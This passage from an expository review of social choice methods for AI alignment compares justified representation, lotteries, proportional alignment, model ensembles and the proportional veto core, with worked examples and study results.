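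They then repeated the selection with a greedy algorithm that ensures JR. At each step, the algorithm finds the comment approved by the most people who don't yet approve anything on the slate, and adds it if at least *n/k* of those people approve it. When no comment meets that threshold, the algorithm fills the remaining places by score.

| Score | Questions where the slate already satisfied JR | Participants approving none of the eight | The same, with JR ensured | Average price |
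|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifiers | 10 of 10 | 5% | 2% | 1.12 |

A platform that bridges by the lowest approval rate would lose about 6% of its score and leave far fewer people unrepresented. The loss in score is small because the algorithm never needed more than two comments to satisfy JR, so the other six or seven places could go to the highest-scoring comments.

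However, the improvement does not come entirely from JR. On a question about how campus administrators had handled the protests, the bridging slate already satisfied JR, although 23% of participants approved nothing on it. There were enough of these people to earn a place on the slate, but they did not agree on a comment. The algorithm still reduced the share who approved nothing to 2%, because it starts by looking for comments that reach as many people as possible. A different method of satisfying JR might have left the original slate unchanged.

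The text classifiers did surprisingly well at representation, given that they don't use votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that comments with the qualities the classifiers measure may appeal to a broader range of people than comments chosen to bridge three political groups. The result could also be an artifact of the predicted votes, because Remesh's model may predict more approval for longer comments, which the classifiers also favor. All the results in the table depend on these predictions, and nobody has yet tried the algorithm on a live platform.

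Requiring JR lowers the score only a little, but JR is also a weak guarantee, since it can leave a large group with no more places than a small one. EJR+ would prevent this. Revel and colleagues note that integer programming, a standard optimization method, can find the highest-scoring slate that satisfies EJR+ when the slate's score is the sum of its comments' scores, as it is for Polis and Remesh. They leave this for future work, so the loss in score from giving groups several places in proportion to their size remains unmeasured.

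### A comparison of selection rules

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, went a step beyond JR by testing balanced JR, which assigns an equal number of people to each statement. They compared six ways of selecting opinions on six of the same Remesh questions:

- *Engagement* chooses the opinions with the most approvals.
- *Bridging* chooses those with the highest minimum approval across political groups.
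- *Diversity* tries to leave no opinion too far from its nearest neighbor on the slate. The distance between two opinions is the share of participants who vote differently on them.
- *JR* and *balanced JR* use greedy algorithms to meet those requirements where they can, and fill any places left over at random.
- *DiverseBJR* is a new method that adds diversity to balanced JR.

DiverseBJR starts from the same greedy procedure as balanced JR. At each step it looks for an opinion that enough still-unassigned people approve, and assigns some of its supporters to it. If several opinions are tied, it picks one with fewer close neighbors. After choosing an opinion, the algorithm excludes that opinion's neighbors when it fills places at random, unless this might make balance impossible. The experiments defined neighbors very broadly, counting two opinions as neighbors unless more than 80% of participants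 voted differently on them. Hafid and colleagues do not prove that a slate with all the desired properties always exists, and their algorithm only approximates one.

The slates were judged by five metrics. Two measure representation: the share of all participants who approve of nothing on the slate, and the median of that share across political groups. Consensus is the approval rate of the slate's best bridging opinion in the group that approves of it least. The coverage gap is the distance from the most neglected opinion to the closest one on the slate. Redundancy is the share of selected opinions that largely repeat another.

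The choice of rule mattered most on two questions. Hafid and colleagues classed these as controversial because five opinions picked at random left more than 20% of participants unrepresented. On these questions, engagement represented people about as well as random selection, or worse. Bridging consistently did better than engagement but usually did worse than the three methods based on JR. DiverseBJR typically had the largest advantage on slates of two or three opinions. On somewhat longer slates, the diversity method could outperform both JR and balanced JR, although it offers no guarantee to groups.

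Bridging had the highest consensus, as expected, while the JR-based methods scored about the same as engagement. Selecting for representation therefore reduced cross-group agreement somewhat, but the opinions selected were no more divisive than the most popular ones. All the methods did better at representation on the four less controversial questions, where random slates of five left fewer than 5% of participants unrepresented.

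This comparison treats bridging and proportionality as alternatives. Hafid and colleagues filled the spare places on their JR slates at random, to avoid relying on another score, whereas Revel and colleagues filled them with bridging comments. The gap in consensus would presumably shrink if the JR-based methods also filled their spare places with bridging comments.

The evidence is also thin. Both studies draw on the same Remesh discussions, so they do not confirm each other independently, and one of the two controversial questions had only 105 participants. Hafid and colleagues repeated their analysis on data from a British study, using 174 groups of five people who had each judged the others' opinions, so no votes had to be predicted. The JR-based methods again improved representation quickly as slates grew. But the public version of those data doesn't include political leanings, so the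 repeat analysis could not include bridging.

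## Whether one answer can be proportional

When a decision ends in a single answer, the requirements for proportional slates rule out almost nothing. With *k* = 1, a group needs *n*/1 = *n* people to claim the only place, so JR protects only a group that includes everyone. Even if all 100 people approve one statement, choosing a different statement that only one of them approves still satisfies JR. In the 60/40 example, no statement has everyone's approval, so any winner satisfies JR, including a statement that nobody approves.

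The stricter requirements don't help, because EJR, EJR+, balanced JR and the core all reduce to the same condition when there is one place. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) note the same problem in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, which studies how to represent many people's rankings by a few. With only one output ranking, any ranking meets their three proportionality requirements unless the voters are unanimous. Lowering the threshold for a claim to more than *n*/(*k* + 1) people, as Becker and colleagues allow, makes things worse for minorities, because with one place a claim then requires more than half of the people. Camp A has a claim and camp B has none.

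To give camp B a share, a developer has to divide the text of the answer, the probability across possible answers, a long series of decisions, or a set of models, rather than places on a slate.

### Space within the answer

An answer can describe several viewpoints, so a developer could divide its length among them in proportion to the size of each group. In a ten-sentence answer, camp A would get six sentences and camp B four. If we treat each sentence as a place on a slate, the guarantees for slates apply, and any ten people out of 100 who agree on a sentence are entitled to one of the ten.

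The length of text given to a view is a poor measure of its influence. If four sentences of a ten-sentence answer present a view as a mistake, the view gets 40% of the space but no support, and a closing recommendation may matter more than everything before it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) warns that even an apparently neutral response can contain hidden framing biases. It is easier to check whether each viewpoint appears in a form its holders accept. The OvertonScore does this by counting the opinion clusters whose members feel represented, but it measures coverage and doesn't give larger groups a larger share of the text.

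Viewpoints can also contradict each other. An essay on eating meat can set out both sides, but a response to a request for erotic fiction can't be 60% refusal and 40% story. Peters considers whether several models could write a compromise document by voting on each piece of text, and finds a related difficulty. If the pieces are short, models with more weight can outvote one with less weight mid-sentence, but two models will rarely propose the same long piece.

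### Probability across repeated answers

A chatbot answers similar questions many times, so a developer can instead divide probability among the possible answers. Suppose these are one a-statement, one b-statement and one c-statement from the 60/40 example. A lottery assigns a probability to each, and a person's benefit is the probability that it picks an answer they approve of.

One way to choose the lottery is to maximize the product of everyone's chances, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. If only a and b were available and a had probability *p*, the product would be *p*⁶⁰ · (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which is highest at *p* = 0.6. Whether c should get some probability too depends on how fast the logarithm of the product rises as each answer gains probability. For each answer, that rate is the sum of 1 divided by each supporter's current chance. It is 60/0.6 = 100 for a, 40/0.4 = 100 for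 b, and 30/0.6 + 20/0.4 = 100 for c. Because the rates are equal, moving probability from one answer to another gains nothing, and the best lottery is 60% a and 40% b. The bridging answer, c, would receive some probability if it had one more supporter in either camp.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, prove several guarantees for this rule. If 10% of people have identical preferences, they get an outcome they like at least 10% of the time. If a group's members have at least one liked outcome in common, their average chance is at least the group's share of the population. The lottery is also in what Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, call the *ex-ante core*. "Ex ante" means that the test applies before the draw. A group S has a valid objection to a lottery p if there is another lottery p′ such that

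(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for everyone in S, with a strict inequality for at least one person.

Here Uᵢ is person i's expected benefit, in this example their chance of getting an answer they approve. To object, a group must be able to do at least as well using only its own share of the probability as it does under the whole current lottery. If the chatbot always gives answer a, camp B can object, because putting its 40% share of the probability on b would raise its members' chances from 0 to 0.4. Under the 60/40 lottery they already have a 0.4 chance, so they would gain nothing by doing this.

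A weakness of the product rule is that people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they like. Aziz and colleagues build on an earlier proof that no rule can prevent this, guarantee every person at least 1/*n*, and avoid lotteries that could be improved for some people without making anyone worse off. Their rule meets the first two conditions but not the third. Each person controls 1/*n* of the probability, and the rule gives it to whichever of that person's liked outcomes has the most supporters. In the example, all of camp A's probability goes to a, which has 60 supporters. In camp B, 20 people like only b, so their probability goes to b. The other 20 like both b and c, and their probability goes to c because it has 50 supporters to b's 40.

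| Lottery | A, likes a and c (30 people) | A, likes only a (30) | B, likes b and c (20) | B, likes only b (20) | In the ex-ante core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| always c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 60% a, 40% b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes |
| 60% a, 20% b, 20% c | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | no |

The honest rule produces the last row, which includes the bridging answer. Camp B can object to this result, because putting its 40% on b would keep half of its members at 0.4 and raise the rest from 0.2 to 0.4.

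*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies random dictatorship, in which one randomly drawn person decides. It proves that a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as this procedure, so a developer doesn't have to hold a separate lottery among users' preferences for each question. The proof assumes that each person values responses by a weighted sum of known features and that the model chooses between options at random with suitable probabilities. Under random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But the strength of those preferences doesn't count, so a person facing serious harm has the same chance of deciding as someone with a mild preference.

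All of these guarantees hold before the draw. Someone who uses the chatbot every day will get close to the promised mix, but a member of camp B who asks one important question has a 60% chance of getting an answer they disapprove of, and that answer is just as one-sided as one chosen by majority vote. For this reason, Blair and Larson use the product rule for a lottery over whole statements, but when they need a single consensus statement, they maximize the score of the least satisfied person, an objective that ignores group size.

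Drawing a whole list of principles at random would not remove the problem either. The 2026 paper *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* shows that no rule can always combine a lottery in the ex-ante core with JR for every list it might draw, even when opinions follow a simple left-right order. A rule can, however, guarantee that every list is within one candidate of satisfying the core. A single answer avoids this conflict only because JR requires so little of it.

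### Shares estimated from comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, bring the idea of a lottery into the training of language models. They sort people by their favorite response. If wₖ is the share of people who rank response yₖ first and π(yₖ) is the probability that the model gives it, then *population-proportional alignment* requires

π(yₖ)/wₖ ≥ α for every response yₖ that someone ranks first.

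The number α lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the population. At α = 1, the probability of each response equals the share of people who rank it first, which is random dictatorship again. Standard training on human feedback can't guarantee any positive α. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, it produces a model that always gives that one, even though 49% prefer the other.

The difficulty is that developers usually collect comparisons between two responses, which don't reveal how many people rank each response first. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with two populations ranking six options. In the first, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, people's rankings vary but everyone puts f fourth. Every head-to-head comparison comes out the same in both populations, although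 f is the favorite of 40% of the first and of nobody in the second.

Kim and colleagues therefore work with an upper limit. People who rank a response first will prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the response's worst head-to-head result, uᵢ. The algorithm gives each response a probability in proportion to this limit:

π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

where M is the number of responses. With two responses, the limits equal the true shares, and a 60/40 population gets a 60/40 model. In the example with six options, a never gets less than 60% in a comparison, while each of the others gets 40% in its worst one. The limits add up to 2.6, so a receives 23% of the probability and each of the others 15%. In the first population, the two favorites, a and f, each get about 38% of their proper share. The four options that nobody ranks first get 62% of all the answers between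 them.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. They also prove that a group with share w cannot raise its favorite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by lying about its lower preferences. This limit is loose, since it allows a group of 10% to reach 55%. The same proof gives tighter limits when a response does badly in some comparison.

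Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule here. If one response beats every other in head-to-head votes, a majoritarian method always chooses it, so other people's favorites are never chosen. Kim and colleagues add a parameter, β, that gradually shifts their method from proportional to majoritarian. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is the chance that a person prefers the method's film to one picked at random. The proportional end had a win rate of 0.60 and an α of 0.49. The majoritarian end had a win rate of 0.78 and an α of 0, about the same as standard training.

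The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on invented questions about favorite colors, with 1,000 simulated people. The proportional setting reached an α of only 0.09, so at least one color appeared less than a tenth as often as its supporters' share required. Direct preference optimization, a standard method, had an α of 0. On more realistic prompts, the proportional setting improved α from 0.38 to 0.50 when the groups differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in preferred level of expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, which adds noise to these figures.

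The definition also uses only each person's first choice. If everyone's second choice were the same compromise, a model with perfect population-proportional alignment would never give it. The product rule could select that compromise, because it counts every answer a person approves.

### Agreement over many decisions

A group that loses one decision can win another. AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) summarizes work by Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Dominik Peters on this idea. How many decisions a group has a claim to depends on its size and on how often its members agree. If 40% of people all approve the same option in 30 of 50 decisions, they have a claim to 0.4 × 30 = 12 decisions.

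In the weaker version of the guarantee, the group's members must between them approve at least 12 different decisions. In the stronger version, a single member must approve at least 12. Phragmén's rule satisfies the weaker version and can handle each decision as it comes, by favoring options popular with people who have been satisfied less often so far. PAV satisfies both versions but needs all the votes in advance. A developer labeling a fixed set of training prompts could collect those votes, but the developer of a deployed chatbot can't know what people will ask next.

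Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data, in which people from many countries judged what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. They treated each country as one voter and trained a model of its preferences, because individuals had given only about 14 answers each. A single model trained on everyone's answers made mostly the same choices as majority voting. Applying proportional rules to the separate models spread satisfaction more equally but slightly lowered the average.

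Proportional decisions on training prompts may not produce a proportional chatbot. Peters suggests that the proportionality could disappear at a later step. In the emoji example, a proportional rule would favor emojis on 40% of prompts. But a reward model that gives each response one score could learn from those labels that responses without emojis are usually better, and training that maximizes the score would then remove emojis altogether.

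Counting decisions also treats them as equally important. A group could get its full 12 decisions on emojis and formatting and lose every decision on abortion. Under Phragmén's rule, the answer to a question also depends on who won earlier questions, so two people who ask the same thing on different days may get opposite answers.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) avoid this inconsistency by looking for a fixed rule that is proportional over time. Their rules score each item by a weighted sum of its features and rank items by score. Each type of voter has its own preferred weights. On average, a type that makes up a share α of the population should agree with the collective ranking on at least a share α of all pairs of items.

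Averaging everyone's weights can produce a rule that is far from proportional. Suppose camp A, with 60% of voters, wants shorter responses and camp B, with 40%, wants longer ones, with equal intensity. The average weight on shortness is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive, so the rule ranks every pair as camp A would. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction and choose the *angular mean*, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' directions. The two camps' directions are 180° apart, and the angular mean lies 72° from camp A and 108° from camp B. If items vary equally in all directions, two rules agree on a fraction 1 − angle/180° of pairs, so the angular mean agrees with camp A on 60% of pairs and with camp B on 40%. Baharav and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption about items, the angular mean agrees with each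 type of voter on a fraction of pairs at least as large as that type's share of voters, for any number of types and features.

The arithmetic is exact, but the resulting rule is strange. A direction 72° away from "shorter is better" has a weight of only 0.31 on shortness and 0.95 on some other feature that neither camp cares about, such as formality. The rule then settles most disputes about length by which response is more formal, which is effectively random, although the same pair of responses always gets the same result.

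The standard is also low for small groups. Two people who rank items at random agree on half of all pairs, so the standard promises better than chance agreement only to groups larger than half the population. In data on who should receive a donated kidney, with 404 people counted as separate types, each person's share was 1/404 of the pairs. The least satisfied person agreed with the angular mean on 135 times that share, which is only a third of the pairs. When the researchers kept just two features to increase disagreement, the angular mean gave everyone at least 3.3 times their share, or 0.8% of pairs, while the arithmetic mean gave someone only 0.3 times theirs. A rule that readjusts for each batch of items gave everyone at least 76 times their share, or about 19% of pairs.

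Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed rule of this type can be proportional within every batch, though the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. The smallest batch has two items and so only one pair to rank. If two camps disagree about that pair, one of them must lose. A chatbot that ranks possible responses and shows only the top one is close to this case, because users don't benefit when the ranking matches their preferences among responses they never see.

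### Several models instead of one

If a developer offers several models, *k* is again greater than 1, and groups can claim models of their own. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) cites a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that objections like those used to define the core could guide decisions about when to build separate AI systems for different groups. With five models and 100 people, any 20 people with similar preferences could ask for one of the models.

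Haghtalab and colleagues apply this idea to public leaderboards, which rank chatbots by users' votes. Suppose people try only the top three models. In the population where 40% rank the six options in reverse, a standard leaderboard lists a, b and c first, so those 40% see only the three models they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues require that, for each omitted model, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to everything in the top *k*. Here the limit is a third, so f has to be in the top three. At *k* = 1 the limit is 100%, so the requirement rules nothing out, as with JR. Their method needs only a modest number of comparisons per user, but the limit they prove for it is at least 16/*k*, which guarantees nothing for lists of 16 or fewer models. In experiments based on real leaderboard data, the method did much better than its proven limit.

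Halpern and colleagues divide weight among several reward functions, each of which can train its own model. They call this ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two responses, the functions that score the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. A single reward function can score only one of the two higher, so when annotators split 60/40, its squared error is at least 0.4² = 0.16. Two functions have no error if the one that favors the majority's response has weight 0.6 and the one that favors the other response has weight 0.4.

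The method works without records of which annotator gave which judgment. It trains one reward model on the annotators' splits, then trains each later one on what the earlier ones leave unexplained. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single deterministic reward function could, and the improvement tapered off at around six models.

But the ensemble may not contain the views people hold. The two populations in the leaderboard example produce identical comparisons, so the second population's rankings form a perfectly calibrated ensemble for the first. Every ranking in that ensemble puts f fourth, so the 40% of the first population whose favorite is f would never get it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't guarantee accurate shares of first choices among three or more responses. It is also easier to calibrate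 an ensemble on average than to guarantee calibration for every pair. Halpern and colleagues' paper on ranking compression proves that a small set of rankings can't always preserve every pairwise split, even when shares are rounded down to whole numbers of rankings, though it can when opinions follow a left-right order.

The meaning of a share then depends on how people reach the models. If the system picks a model at random, the ensemble is a lottery. If it combines all the models' answers, it again has to divide space among them. If users choose a model themselves, group size hardly matters, because a person in a group of 5% can use a suitable model as often as a person in a group of 60%. The developer only has to make sure everyone has a model they can accept.

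When people can choose among models, small differences between the models can grow. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes a process in which people tend to pick the model closest to their politics, and each model then moves toward the average feedback of its own users. The models can end up further apart unless something pulls them back toward a common baseline. The work on calibrated rewards favors a small ensemble partly to limit such echo chambers.

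### Which decisions can be shared

A group's share has a precise definition in a lottery, a series of decisions or a set of models, but not in the space within an answer, because nobody has a way to measure how much influence a sentence gives to the view it expresses. Even where the share is precisely defined, the decision may not be suitable for sharing.

Aziz and colleagues recommend mixtures for frequent, low-stakes decisions. For rare, high-stakes decisions, they prefer a single outcome and consider randomization second best. Choices about emojis, tone and story endings are frequent and low-stakes. A user who dislikes one result loses little, and variety may be welcome in itself. Halpern and colleagues likewise recommend drawing from their ensemble for creative work, but think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues.

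Proportionality makes less sense when people disagree about facts. Peters points out that annotators' preferences mix judgments of quality with differences in values. If 40% of annotators believe a false medical claim, a proportional model would repeat the claim in 40% of its answers about it, which would benefit nobody.

A limit on what the chatbot will do is the hardest case. Suppose 60% of people want it to refuse a request and 40% want it to comply, and the developer programs a lottery with those odds. A user who asks five times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, so persistent users will almost always get the outcome the minority prefers. If the developer prevents this by fixing the result for each user, two people with the same need get different treatment for no reason that either could accept. Separate models would also fail if users could switch to one that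 complies. Such a limit has to apply to everyone, which leaves no share of the outcome to give camp B, though the camp's size could still entitle it to veto some possible limits.

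## Proportional veto: minority protection when only one outcome is chosen

When only one option can win, groups can still share the power to reject options. *The proportional veto principle* (Moulin, 1981) builds a theory of voting on this idea, in which a group with 40% of the people can veto roughly 40% of the options.

Moulin extended a simpler procedure that Mueller proposed in 1978. Each voter proposes one option, and the status quo counts as one more. Voters then take turns striking out the option they like least until one is left, so nobody ends up with their worst option. But the procedure only works with exactly one more option than there are voters, and Ianovski and Kondratev note in *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) that it does not treat voters alike, because they act in a fixed order. Moulin instead gave the veto to coalitions, which can be any set of voters.

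A coalition with a share *t* of the people *blocks* an option if more than a share 1 − *t* of all the options are ones that every member prefers to that option. The coalition could then strike out less than a share *t* of the options and leave only ones that all its members like better. The options that no coalition blocks form the *proportional veto core*.

Take the request for erotic fiction again, with three equally weighted options: the chatbot always refuses (a), always complies (b), or complies only for verified adults (c). The 60 people in camp A rank them a, c, b, and the 40 in camp B rank them b, c, a.

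- Camp B needs more than 60% of the options to block something. All its members prefer b and c to a, and these are 66.7% of the options, so camp B blocks a.
- Camp A needs more than 40%. All its members prefer a and c to b, so camp A blocks b.
- Camp A prefers only a to c, and camp B prefers only b to c. One option is 33.3% of the total, too little for either camp. A coalition with members from both camps can't agree on anything better than c, so c survives.

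A majority vote would have chosen a, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40.

Now suppose camp A has 70 people and camp B has only 30. To block a, camp B would have to prefer more than 70% of the options to it, and b and c make up only two thirds. Camp A needs only more than 30%, so a by itself is enough for it to block both b and c. Only a remains. With three equally weighted options, the compromise wins only if each camp has more than a third of the people.

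### Why the core is never empty

Moulin proved that at least one option always survives, and Mueller's procedure shows why. Suppose voters have struck out every option except x. Each member of a coalition struck out an option while x was still available, so each prefers x to the option they struck out. A set of options that the whole coalition prefers to x can't include any of those, or x itself. If the coalition has 40 of the 100 voters, the set can contain at most 60 of the 101 options, and the coalition would need 61 to block x.

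For other numbers of voters and options, Ianovski and Kondratev propose *veto by consumption*, in which all voters veto at the same time. Every option starts with the same capacity, say 100 units. Each voter uses up their least favorite remaining option at the same speed, and moves on to the next when it is gone. With 60 people in camp A and 40 in camp B, option b runs out first. Camp A then starts on option c, but c still has 50 units left when camp B uses up option a, so c wins. Ianovski and Kondratev also found a fast way to compute the whole core without checking every possible coalition.

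The core can contain many candidates. In one of Ianovski and Kondratev's examples, with four voters and five candidates, the core contains only one candidate, but adding a fifth voter increases that to four. Each voter's share drops from 25% to 20%, so a single voter can no longer veto any of the five candidates alone. If many voters rank a few candidates at random, about half of the candidates are in the core on average. When the core contains more than one candidate, a designer needs a second rule to choose among them.

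### A compromise that depends on group size

The change from c to a is abrupt because there are only three options. Suppose there are instead 100 possible rules, numbered from strictest to most permissive. Everyone in camp A prefers lower numbers, and everyone in camp B prefers higher ones. With a 60/40 split, camp A blocks rule 42 and everything above it, because more than 40 rules are stricter than each of these. Camp B blocks rule 39 and everything below it, because more than 60 rules are more permissive than each of these. Only rules 40 and 41 survive. With a 70/30 split, the survivors are rules 30 and 31, and with a 95/5 split, they are rules 5 and 6.

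So the result is a compromise closer to what the larger camp wants. Each camp vetoes the options it likes least, which tend to be the other camp's favorites, leaving the options that neither camp has enough vetoes to remove. Under minimum group approval, by contrast, a named group counts the same at any size. If each camp approved the 60 rules nearest its own end, rules 41 to 60 would all get a perfect score, whether camp B was 40% of the population or 5%. The veto core also doesn't need named groups, since any set of people can act as a coalition.

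Proportional veto has a close formal link to proportional slates. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, note that veto by consumption is the same as a version of Phragmén's method for ranked ballots, with every ballot reversed. Phragmén's method normally gives each group its share of the places on a list. Reversing the ballots makes that a share of the rejections, which is how a proportional principle can lead to a bridging outcome.

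It does so only if someone has proposed a compromise. If the only options are to refuse and to comply, each camp prefers 50% of the options to the one it wants to block. Camp A needs more than 40%, so it can block compliance. Camp B needs more than 60%, so it can block nothing. With two options, the proportional veto is therefore majority rule. More options give small groups more protection. If a group makes up a fraction *t* of the people and its members agree on the worst option, they can block it when there are more than 1/*t* equally weighted options, which means more than 20 for a group of 5%.

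Whether a minority should have this power depends on the decision. Ianovski and Kondratev give an example in which 60 people favor one option and 40 rank it last. They point out that a president whom 60% of the public constantly opposed would struggle to govern, which favors the majority's choice. But if the same rankings came from a vote to settle an armed conflict, an outcome that 40% find intolerable is unlikely to stop the violence. The veto core also ignores how strongly people feel, so a group can veto an option it merely likes less than the others.

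### Unlimited statements

A language model can write endlessly many statements, so "40% of the options" no longer has an obvious meaning. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) solves this by assuming a fixed source of statements, such as a model with a particular prompt. It weights each set of statements by the probability that the source produces a statement in that set.

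They also allow for some error. A coalition T, out of *n* people, *ε-blocks* a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

weight of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The *critical ε* of a statement is the smallest nonnegative ε at which no coalition can do this. It measures the strongest objection to the statement. Each coalition has a total, which is its share of the people plus the weight of the statements that all its members prefer to this one. The critical ε is the largest total minus 1, or 0 if that is negative.

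| | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical ε with a 60/40 split | 0.07 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Critical ε with a 70/30 split | 0 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

With infinitely many statements, some error must be allowed. If everyone agrees that each statement in an endless series is better than the one before, everyone together blocks every statement, and none has a critical ε of 0. But for any ε above 0, Chooi and colleagues prove that the statements that no group ε-blocks have a total weight of at least ε. At ε = 0.1, 30 random statements have a 95% chance of including at least one such statement.

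Finding out which one it is takes much more work. The method that Chooi and colleagues propose is a sampled version of voting by veto. It draws a large number of statements, picks a person at random, asks which remaining statement they like least, and removes it. It then repeats this with another random person until one statement is left. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the number of statements it draws is

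τ = (8/ε²) · log( (32/(ε²δ)) · log(32/(ε²δ)) ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions. The number doesn't depend on the size of the population or the source of the statements. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of statements and questions any method needs grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the error takes roughly four times as many.

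The questions are also hard to answer, since the first person would have to find their least favorite of 10,800 statements. People could compare two statements at a time instead, but this would take about 58 million comparisons, and a number of that order is unavoidable in the worst case. In practice, a model would have to predict most of the answers, or the organizers would have to use a much smaller sample and give up the guarantee.

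### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested how well a small sample works by simulating voters with 100 adult personas at a time, from a set modeled on the US census. GPT-5 mini wrote a statement for each persona on a topic such as abortion, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The voting rules used only 20 random voters and 20 random statements. The researchers measured the winner's critical ε against all 100 voters and all 100 statements, and did this about 40 times per topic.

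They compared veto by consumption with four standard rules. Borda chooses the statement with the best average rank. Schulze relies on head-to-head majorities. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices, and plurality picks the one with the most. The interest in Schulze comes from the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements with a language model and uses this rule to choose among them. These are the results for abortion, the most polarized topic:

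| Rule | Mean critical ε | 99th percentile | Runs below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Borda | 0.008 | 0.14 | 88% |
| Schulze | 0.011 | 0.14 | 75% |
| Instant runoff | 0.020 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Plurality | 0.087 | 0.33 | 45% |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.31 | 58% |

The standard rules came in the same order on all six topics, and also on real rankings from the public library PrefLib. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every simulated topic, presumably because it counts only first choices and ignores how many people rank a statement near the bottom. Schulze's average critical ε is small, though more than ten times that of veto by consumption, but it occasionally gives a bad result. With a critical ε of 0.14, for example, 60% of the voters might all prefer 54% of the statements to the winner.

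Veto by consumption was bound to do well on this measure because it is designed to find a member of the core. The test did show that 20 voters and 20 statements were usually enough, far fewer than the proof requires. It doesn't show whether people would recognize the winner as common ground. The simulated voters' preferences also depended on how the researchers elicited them. When the researchers had GPT-5 mini score the statements instead of ranking them, its scores mostly followed the order in which they presented the statements. They avoided this by having it repeatedly pick its ten favorites and ten least favorites.

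Chooi and colleagues also had a GPT model write new consensus statements. Some prompts gave it only the topic. Others added the 20 statements, and some of these also included the voters' rankings or personas. They tested this on the mixed population and on all-conservative and all-progressive populations of personas. The table gives the mean critical ε for abortion.

| Source of the statement | Mixed | Conservative | Progressive |
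|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Model, given the topic only | 0.010 | 0.278 | 0.019 |
| Model, given 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 | 0.010 |
| Model, given statements and rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.006 |
| Model, given the topic and personas | 0.003 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| Random statement from outside the 100 | 0.070 | 0.136 | 0.221 |

From the results for mixed populations, Chooi and colleagues conclude that the statements the model writes as common ground fit the veto core well. This holds for abortion, but less so for the other topics. Given only the 20 statements, the model wrote a new one that beat a random outside statement on only two of the six topics. On abortion, all four of its versions did well among progressives, but three did worse than a random statement among conservatives. The model's middle position on abortion was apparently much closer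 to what progressives would accept, and even giving it the voters' full rankings did not correct this.

### Whoever chooses the source shapes the result

A coalition's power to block depends on the weight of the statements it prefers, so the source of the statements can determine the winner. In the three-option example, changing the weights changes which option survives, even though nobody's preferences change.

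| Weights of a, c and b | Survivor with a 60/40 split | Survivor with a 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | c | a |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | a | a |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | c | c |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | b | b |

In the last row, camp B's favorite, b, wins although 70% of the people rank it last. Camp A can block b only if the options it prefers to b have more than 30% of the weight, and those options, a and c, together have only 20%. Camp B, with 30% of the people, can block both a and c. A company that wanted the chatbot to comply could get this result by prompting its model to write mostly permissive statements. Participants could do the same by submitting many rewordings of b, if each counted as a separate option. Proportional slates are much less vulnerable to such flooding.

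Chooi and colleagues argue that the weights should matter. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. A group of 2% of voters can block the insult because it prefers 99% of the output to the insult and needs to prefer only 98%. Schulze ignores how many copies of a statement there are, so the insult wins if voters see all the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult. The weights are useful here because a statement the model rarely writes is probably a fringe view. But this assumes that the source is fair, and Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that it has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. Agreeing on a source is another collective decision with a single outcome, and using the veto core to make it would require another source.

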